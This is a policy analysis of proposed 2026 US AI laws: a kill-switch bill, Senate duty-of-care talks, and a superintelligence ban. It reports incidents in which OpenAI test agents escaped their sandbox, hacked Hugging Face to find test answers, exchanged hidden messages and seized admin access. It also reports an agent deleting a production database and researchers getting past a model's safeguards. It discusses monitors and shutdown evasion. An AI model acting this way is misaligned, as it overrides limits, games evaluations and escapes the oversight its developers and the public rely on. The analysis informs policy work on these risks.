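The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. It then trained a filter that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this on X, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Public access to Fable returned the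 next day.

In the second incident, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately turned off, in an environment without direct internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software inside that environment, got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

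OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release had driven the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part. Agents working on separate tasks had left each other messages and shared what they found. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

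The sponsors said in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that their bill addressed the problems behind both incidents. But the text that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI did. The drafters probably wrote it without the breach in mind, which would help explain why the bill fits the breach so poorly.

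### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose developer used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Homeland Security Secretary would calculate the cost from current American cloud prices, regardless of what the developer paid.

The developer with 50,000 chips from the earlier examples would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that computing is worth about $139 million, and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1.40, the same computing is worth $97 million, and the bill does not cover the model. A threshold in dollars therefore lets developers use more computation before the bill applies as chips get cheaper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had wanted the Romney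 framework's computing threshold to fall instead.

To be a "covered entity", a company must also operate the technology, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Those who operate or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue condition is hard to apply to new products. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means each system separately, Anthropic would not have been a covered entity for Fable 5 that summer. If it means all of a company's covered systems together, as the sponsors probably intended, revenue from older models would count. Even under that reading, a new company could spend $1 billion training its first model and stay outside the bill until the year after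 its sales reached $500 million.

The Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The updates could correct some of these problems, and would have to consider what models can do, the national security risks and the cost to small businesses. This would allow the thresholds to change without an act of Congress, but it would also let an agency decide much of the law's scope. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a CyberScoop opinion article opposing the bill, objected that CISA would have too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is.

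### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules on shutdown. Under them, every covered company would need the technical ability to:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or actions;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
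- shut the system down.

Suspending a pattern of use is the most precise of these. In June, it might have meant blocking requests that resembled the Amazon researchers' technique while leaving the rest of Fable running. Anthropic's new filter did roughly that, but only after the company had cut off all its customers.

When writing the rules, CISA would have to consider a graduated set of responses to a "credible risk" of an incident. A company might slow the system down, give it less computing power, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version before shutting anything down. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu called the bill's response "graduated by design". This slightly overstates the bill, which would not require CISA to adopt such a framework.

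Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is reasonable for an investigation but slow for an emergency. The agents at Hugging Face went from finding exposed passwords to controlling servers in about two days. Unless a company chose to report sooner, the Secretary might receive the report long after a shutdown order could have helped.

CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut down a system, so the standards could appear up to three months after the compulsory rules were due. Companies might therefore have to build their shutdown systems before seeing the government's advice.

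### Four kinds of incident

An emergency order depends on a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
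- a loss-of-control scenario occurs.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act defines a **loss-of-control scenario** as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) described this as carrying out a "risky action" the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition does not mention risk. Like the definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, it requires neither harm nor an inability to stop the system.

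The word "goal" could cause trouble, because an AI agent can do something terrible while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. Lieu's own example was an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a login credential problem that the company presumably wanted fixed. OpenAI's models were likewise trying to solve the test OpenAI had set them.

The definition partly deals with this by listing examples of loss of control, including disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. All four concern how a system behaves, whatever its goal. But the definition presents them as examples of pursuing an unintended goal, so a company could argue that a system that does one of these things while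 pursuing its intended goal falls outside the definition. The drafters could remove this doubt by making each behaviour count as loss of control by itself.

### How an emergency order would work

If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order.

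A company ordered to shut down a model must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA then verifies the shutdown, if necessary by inspecting the site. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of receiving the order, but the model must stay off in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

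A company that violates the bill's ordinary duties, such as maintaining a shutdown capability or reporting incidents, could owe up to $2 million a day. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to offer a hearing before imposing either penalty.

At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost:

25 × $20 million = $500 million

That equals the minimum revenue at which the bill covers a company. A company that only just qualified could lose a year's revenue from its AI system in less than a month. A much larger company might be able to bear the fine. One that earned $20 billion a year from its system would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum and still keep almost two-thirds of its revenue. The Secretary's stronger option against such a company is to refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a judge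 to enforce the order.

The bill also contains a grace period that could undermine these provisions. If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill treats the violation as never having occurred. This is reasonable for a late report or a faulty log, but the grace period could also apply when a company receives a shutdown order and finds that its switch does not work. Read literally, the bill would let the company take 30 days to repair the switch and owe nothing, although the fines would otherwise have reached $600 million. The sponsors could prevent this by limiting the grace period to violations that do not involve an emergency order.

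### Would the Hugging Face breach count?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The main model was also unreleased, and the bill covers a company only if it offers its technology to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out both problems, and CyberScoop criticized the bill for exempting the events that prompted it. The sponsors' press release attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol alone, which made the bill appear to fit the incident better.

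A government lawyer could still argue that the break-in fell outside the exemption, even if the test began within it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the models were working on the test throughout, and that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

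The bill might cover unreleased models, because its definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost and does not require a release. OpenAI sells other models, so if the bill counts a company's covered systems together, its duties might extend to the models OpenAI keeps for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach, which included copying some private data, gives the government a second argument for applying the bill.

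The strongest case for applying the bill comes from events before the test. In May and June, OpenAI's agents exchanged unauthorised messages and reached the internet during training, which is not obviously a structured test. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. If it counted as a loss-of-control scenario and the bill had been law, a report would have been due by about mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. However, OpenAI says the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what the earlier team had seen, and a company is unlikely to report an incident on time if it fails to recognise it.

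OpenAI could already stop its models but didn't know that it needed to, so a kill switch would not have solved its main problem either. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it was using by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. Before the incident, OpenAI had monitored much of its other work but not these tests, and the bill would not require it to monitor them.

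The testing exemption spares companies from having to report an emergency when they deliberately provoke a model into resisting shutdown in a sealed laboratory. Without it, they might run fewer such experiments. A narrower exemption could protect this work by ending as soon as a model affects anything outside the test environment. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report, noted that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked other companies during security tests, which raises the same question about the exemption's scope.

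### An order that has to wait for an incident

The bill's emergency power requires a finding that an incident "has occurred". The words "credible risk" appear only in the section on what CISA should consider when it writes rules. But Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", and Lieu also described the power as covering models that pose a catastrophic risk.

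This still leaves some room to prevent loss of control, because three of the four kinds of incident do not require any harm. For example, if an agent working for a bank disabled its own monitor, the Secretary could order its developer to suspend the agent even if it had moved no money.

The Act would work differently for misuse. Suppose university researchers show that a released chatbot can guide untrained people through making a dangerous virus, but the chatbot has not resisted shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The Secretary would probably have to wait until ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. By then the virus might be spreading by itself, and turning off the chatbot would do little about the epidemic, though it would prevent others from using the chatbot to make another virus.

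Excluding test results makes waiting more likely. In the earlier example of Hawley and Blumenthal's program, a model disabled its shutdown control in six of 200 trials. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, that result could not justify an order because it came from a test. The two bills would therefore need changes to work together, even though one would produce the evidence needed for an order under the other.

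The June directive has the same problem. Nobody had reported any harm from the Amazon researchers' technique, and using Fable to find software flaws does not clearly fit any of the four categories, so the Secretary probably could not have used the new power against Fable. Since the bill leaves export-control law unchanged, officials worried about a similar model could issue another directive.

Lieu compares the bill to food, toy and car recalls, but the agencies that oversee those recalls can act before a defective product hurts anyone. One compromise would allow limited measures, such as suspending a single capability, on evidence of a credible risk, and reserve a full shutdown for actual incidents. But officials would then have to act on predictions, which are easier to exaggerate than events. Anthropic and the government disagreed about that kind of evidence in June.

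### Copies that nobody can switch off

A company can switch off a model only on computers it controls, so a kill switch has no effect on copies that others run from published weights. Lieu acknowledged on CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, and called them "a difficult problem". He left open the possibility of including them later in an alert system.

When CISA updates the bill's definitions, it would have to consider how companies make weights available, so it could try to bring some open-weight developers under the rules. Those developers would still have no way to control copies that had already been downloaded. CISA could perhaps require large cloud companies to stop hosting a dangerous open model, which would remove the easiest way to run it, but anyone with enough chips of their own could keep running it.

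A shutdown order could also fail if the model had been stolen or had copied itself, because the company could shut down the original while the copy kept running elsewhere. The shutdown therefore has to happen before the weights leave the company, which again depends on early detection. The bill lists unauthorised access to a system's own weights as a sign of loss of control, but it sets no security standard for protecting them. The Romney bill would have required one.

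OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, the bill will cover a shrinking share of the systems capable of such attacks. That is a serious limit but not a good reason to exempt the leading companies, because they usually reach new capabilities first.

### Could the government abuse the power?

The loss-of-control definition is broad enough to cover minor events. A customer-service agent that changed one of its own restrictions without permission might qualify, even if nobody noticed any effect. Large companies run millions of agents, so an administration that wanted to punish a company could probably find an incident to cite. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic earlier in 2026 shows that this concern is plausible.

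The bill has some protections. The response must be proportionate, and the Secretary must send Congress a report explaining the finding and naming the company. A court can review the order. None of these protections worked quickly for Anthropic in June, when it received a letter with no specifics.

But the protections have gaps. The report to Congress has no deadline. The Secretary would hear the first appeal against the Secretary's own order, and could reject it by doing nothing. The order has no expiry date, so a model could stay off until the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened. If orders lapsed after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended them, officials could still act quickly.

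The sponsors answer that the government is already shutting down models without rules for doing so. Lieu wrote that in June Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". This is a strong argument for writing a procedure, but it would be stronger if the bill required officials to use that procedure instead of the older powers. Under the current bill, an administration could choose whichever had fewer safeguards.

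Foreign governments have a related worry, that Washington could shut off the US technology they use. The day before the bill's introduction, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). CyberScoop asked which foreign government would want American agents under those conditions, and noted that Europe was already trying to depend less on US companies. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argued that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that customers will prefer agents their developers can control. That argument may persuade an American bank, but it would be less reassuring to a European ministry, because another country's government could order the ministry's supplier to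 stop its agents. Still, the June directive had already shown foreign customers that Washington could cut them off without this bill.

### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a widely used model could do serious damage. CyberScoop warned that companies are building AI agents into banking, online commerce, power grids and water systems, and that the bill would deliberately create a point of failure in all of them. CyberScoop compared the plan to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year.

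The comparison to the Clipper Chip is weaker than it sounds, because the chip gave the government a way into private messages, as CyberScoop acknowledged, whereas a kill switch affects only whether a system runs. Under the bill, officials would also have to send an order to the company rather than shut the system down themselves. A company that hosts its own model already has most of the controls it would need to comply. Anthropic disabled two models on the day it received the June directive. An attacker could still try to seize those controls, so the bill should require companies to protect them.

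The more convincing objection is that a shutdown could disrupt services that rely on the model. For example, a water company might use a covered model to manage its pumps. If the model is shut down without warning, staff may have to run the pumps by hand, and a company that has cut its staff may not have enough people. The developer would have to notify the water company only "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice.

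CISA would have to consider possible harm to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems or earlier versions when writing its rules. The Secretary has no separate duty to consider either when issuing an order, though a disproportionate order would be open to challenge. Switching to an earlier version is often practical. For example, when Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But customers would need to have tested the earlier version beforehand, particularly if it made different mistakes, and it might share the fault that caused the shutdown.

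The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raised a different objection. It described an AI that attacks the power grid after changing the passwords on its own servers and locking out its operators, and dismissed such scenarios as science fiction. That dismissal became harder to defend after OpenAI reported in August that its agents had gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. The scenario does show that a kill switch must be somewhere the AI system can't reach, and the bill leaves that to CISA.

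### Lieu's push for a vote before January

The sponsors cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters, including majorities of both parties, supported requiring companies to keep a guaranteed shutdown capability. The release did not include voters' views on letting the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown, which is the more contentious part. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, backed the bill as a step in the right direction but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

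Nathaniel Moran, who had introduced a separate bill in June on reporting AI incidents, said in a statement that the issue of control required "achievable policy", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The Senate had no matching bill at first. In mid-September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill, Stanciuc reported, but senators did not expect it to advance.

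Since August, Lieu has been asking for a vote this year. On 9 November he told Bloomberg Government that the bill was "a common sense idea" and that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session. The bill avoids one common obstacle because it would displace state law only on the disclosure of information that companies give the government. Lieu opposes federal AI standards that stop states from going further, which puts him at odds with the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

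At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. The committee, both chambers and the president had about five weeks left to act on it, and the Republican Speaker had said that AI companies could police themselves. If the bill does not become law in that time, Lieu will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of the House and he becomes chair of their caucus.

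## The Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill in September 2026

While Lieu was seeking a vote in the House, three senators were privately writing their own bill. It had a large advantage because one of them, John Thune of South Dakota, was the Republican majority leader and could put it on the Senate's schedule. The others were Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the senior Democrat in the talks. On 10 September 2026 a bill seemed about a week away, but by 29 September the talks had stalled and the senators had published no text. Most of what is known about the bill's terms comes from aides and lobbyists whom reporters did not name.

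### A bill that was already late

In the previous Congress, the Commerce Committee approved an earlier bill by Thune and Klobuchar on AI innovation and accountability. Aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on it. Under the earlier bill, companies would have certified for themselves that their highest-risk systems met federal standards.

The three senators were close to proposing the new bill in July, but a disagreement with Anthropic put it on hold. This account comes from Newsquawk's summary, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, of what unnamed sources told Punchbowl News. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to make companies disclose their systems' risks to the public, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, presumably a standing power to halt a model.

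On 21 July, the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). Cruz then cancelled a committee markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### From the warnings to the stall

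In the week of 7 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, saying one reason was that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. Solender reported that several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly that week about existential risks from their companies' products. Their statements are good evidence of what some people close to the technology believe, but weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because senators had no way to check the predictions.

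*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on Thursday 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Unnamed sources said a resignation at Anthropic had largely motivated the bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). But the senators had nearly agreed on a bill in July, so the resignation more likely revived the effort than started it.

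The optimism lasted about a day. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, had posted her concerns on X on 9 September. By Friday morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) had reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. Later that day, Reuters published the main terms in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), and on Monday it added details in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

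| Reported term | Who described it to Reuters |
|---|---|
| A duty of care for developers of the most advanced models | Two Senate aides |
| Federal power to block the release of models judged unsafe | A Senate aide and a person familiar with the talks |
| Displacement of state laws on certain AI risks | Two Senate aides |
| Commerce Department power to demand proof of precautions and send auditors | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |

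The senators themselves have confirmed less. Cruz wrote on X that the three were working on legislation to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar said she wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race.

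Cruz's description mentions misuse but not loss of control, even though fear of uncontrollable AI had made the talks urgent. One of the aides also gave an example of misuse, in which a bad actor uses AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The term "catastrophic risks" could include a system that escapes its developer, but without a text, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill covered that.

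Thune still called the bill the "right approach" on 15 September, but was unsure whether it would get "any traction". Several Senate Republicans told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. The House had only one week in session before the election on 3 November, and the Senate had three. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with his own kill-switch bill, told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. He planned to ask for unanimous consent for his bill, which would leave companies in control of the switch. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill quickly, but any senator can block it by objecting.

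By 28 September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). The next day, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

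### What a duty of care would require

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and a court usually decides after an accident whether a driver met it. Under the reported terms, AI companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.

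Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable". American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of the harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and the disaster it guards against would cost $100 billion.

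- If the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of disaster by one in 1,000, it prevents $100 million of damage a year on average. The company should install it.
- If it lowers the chance by one in 10,000, it prevents only $10 million a year. The company may reasonably leave it out.

Two experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance that a new model helps someone start an epidemic. A duty of care would therefore mean little until Congress, the Commerce Department or a court decided which tests and safeguards it required.

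Under the licence in the 2024 Romney framework, a developer could not release a finished model until officials approved it. Under a duty of care alone, the developer could release the model on its own judgment but would have to be able to defend that decision later. The duty would continue after release, so the developer would have to respond if users found a way around its safeguards. It could also cover new dangers without an amendment from Congress. But a licence gives the company a clear answer and gives officials a chance to stop a mistake before it reaches the public.

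The main weakness of a duty of care is that it is enforced after harm occurs. The threat of a lawsuit or a fine makes companies more careful, but enforcement would not undo an epidemic. That may be why the negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block releases. With that power, the bill would have resembled the Romney group's final bill, which let developers go ahead unless an official refused. But the leaked terms did not require developers to notify the government before a release, so officials might not have known about a model in time to block it.

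The negotiators had not settled what role the courts would play. In the version that Reuters described, a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. If the block stayed in force during the case, the delay would hurt the company. In June, for example, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks under a directive that the government later withdrew. If officials had to persuade a judge first, the company would be better protected, but the company might publish the model's weights before the judge ruled.

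### What divided the negotiators

Stan identified control of the safety tests as the main dispute. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cantwell wanted the law to require that scientists at the national laboratories test whether a model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help someone develop biological or nuclear weapons. A duty of care could be much weaker than either proposal if it let a company choose its own tests and then explain why they were reasonable.

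Cantwell was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, though she had given feedback earlier, according to Roll Call. Leaving her out made it easier for the other three to agree but harder for them to pass a bill, because Republicans held 53 seats and needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes, and many Democrats would look to their senior member on the committee for guidance. In March she had said she was "committed" to developing a federal standard that would give people "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use", according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). But on the Senate floor on 15 September, she complained that colleagues wanted to let the industry do as it liked.

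Preemption was the other obvious obstacle. Cruz had tried to ban state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate rejected the attempt 99 to 1. That September he published a framework with five pillars, one of which was to "prevent burdensome state AI regulations" (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). The 2026 draft was narrower and would have displaced state laws only on certain risks, but those were probably the risks that state laws on frontier models address. Democrats would have had to give up known state rules in exchange for an undefined federal duty. Some later proposals avoided this problem by setting a federal minimum that states could exceed.

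It is unclear which disagreement stopped the talks. Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed only that they had no deal. Cantwell's objections are on the record, but the July dispute over injunctions is known only from unnamed sources.

### The case against a new law

Leaders of several large AI companies called for slower development in mid-September, and AI-related stocks fell worldwide on 14 September. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described a conflict between the industry's warnings and "political intransigence in Washington". President Trump and Speaker Johnson, however, had several serious arguments against changing the law.

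Trump's best argument was that the government already had the powers it needed. In his posts of 14 September, he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The directive against Anthropic supports the first claim, because officials used export controls to get two leading models taken offline within a day, without any new law. But those controls do not require a company to test anything. A safeguard that depends on the president's judgment also fails if he is wrong, and Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

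Johnson argued that companies worried about the pace of development should slow down on their own. "They don't need the government to tell them," he said on 15 September. This is a fair challenge to an executive who warns of extinction while training a larger model, but it overlooks competition. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that continues, and the danger remains. A law that binds every American developer would remove much of that disadvantage.

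Johnson and Trump also feared losing to China. Johnson said the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, and Trump wrote that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to impede AI. Trump also expected AI and data centres to become the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil or the internet. If that is even partly right, a badly designed law could be very expensive. The argument is strongest against a moratorium, which the Senate negotiators were not proposing.

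Senate Republican leaders did not all share this opposition. Thune wanted a narrow law. His deputy, John Barrasso, was more doubtful, citing the short calendar and other priorities. This caution is reasonable, since a bill that senators finish in two weeks of public alarm may contain mistakes that take years to correct. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" label, suggested that the industry first run "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. Congress could then put some of the results into law. His plan would draw on the companies' expertise, but it would also let them draft their own rules first.

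Trump's opposition weakened the talks. On 14 September he said existing authorities were adequate, which suggested to Rozen that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules. Republican senators therefore had little reason to make difficult concessions to Democrats. On 29 September, the day the stall became public, Johnson joined Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

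### Trump's change of tone

On 4 October, within three weeks of calling the danger a hoax, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, Thorbecke wrote.

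Trump still did not support the Senate's approach. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He now accepted that AI could be dangerous but still preferred to handle the danger through the executive branch, voluntary promises and diplomacy. By November he might have been more willing than in September to sign a narrow bill that displaced state laws, but a bill that let officials block models would probably still have met resistance.

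### After the election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By early December, there was no public sign that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had resumed their talks, and Senate Democrats were looking past the lame-duck session. They were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

AI had also become an issue in the Democrats' leadership contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both that the Senate was "acting too slowly". In the letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), he asked the next majority leader for a plan on the first day, including support for outside evaluations of AI models and measures against cyber and biological risks. He also suggested a select committee on AI and asked colleagues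 to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human work.

According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen replied with a plan to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate and create a joint committee with the House. He wanted mandatory independent evaluations of the leading AI companies and liability for the risks that developers create. His position on testing is closer to Cantwell's than to a duty of care that lets companies choose their own tests.

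The election gave Democrats a reason to wait, because in January they would control the committees and Cantwell would be in line to replace Cruz as chair. But Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would still need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every senator voted, they would need at least 11 Republican senators to override him, as well as two-thirds of the House.

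## The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence

While Senate negotiators looked for ways to make AI development safer, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, set out to stop part of it. Both had backed the 2023 nuclear-launch bill. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would ban AI that surpasses human thinking and less capable systems that show signs of reaching that level. It would also pause work on advanced models until a new cabinet department could regulate them.

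The sponsors based much of their case on the companies' conduct. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders' office, states that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The release also quoted 2025 promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop developing systems they could not operate safely, and a similar 2023 commitment by Anthropic. Sanders and Casar said the bill would hold the companies to these promises. It would go further, because the companies had promised to stop only if their safeguards fell short, and the bill's pause would apply regardless of how good the safeguards were.

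### Two definitions of superintelligence

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would count a system as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The sponsors raised the threshold for the first test before they released the bill's text. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. Under the final wording, a system that only matches human performance would be allowed. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses the lower threshold, but only to decide what the Energy Department should study.

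The first test still depends on which humans officials choose for comparison. Suppose they test a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it beats the average adult at 80 of them but the best specialist at only 30. The model would be illegal if officials compared it with average adults but legal if they compared it with specialists. The choice of tasks could also change the result, since the model would do better on a list with a lot of programming than on one with a lot of negotiation. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, called the plan naive about "the complexities in benchmarking". He wrote on the day of the announcement, before the text was out, but the new wording did not solve that problem.

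The second test, whether a model could overpower humanity, avoids the comparison with people. Nobody can safely run this test, so officials would have to infer the answer from smaller experiments. The bill therefore also bans systems that show warning signs.

### Would the bill outlaw AI already in use?

The bill calls these signs "superintelligence precursor characteristics". It defines them as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). That article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe these among them:

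- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- giving "uplift", or extra help, to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

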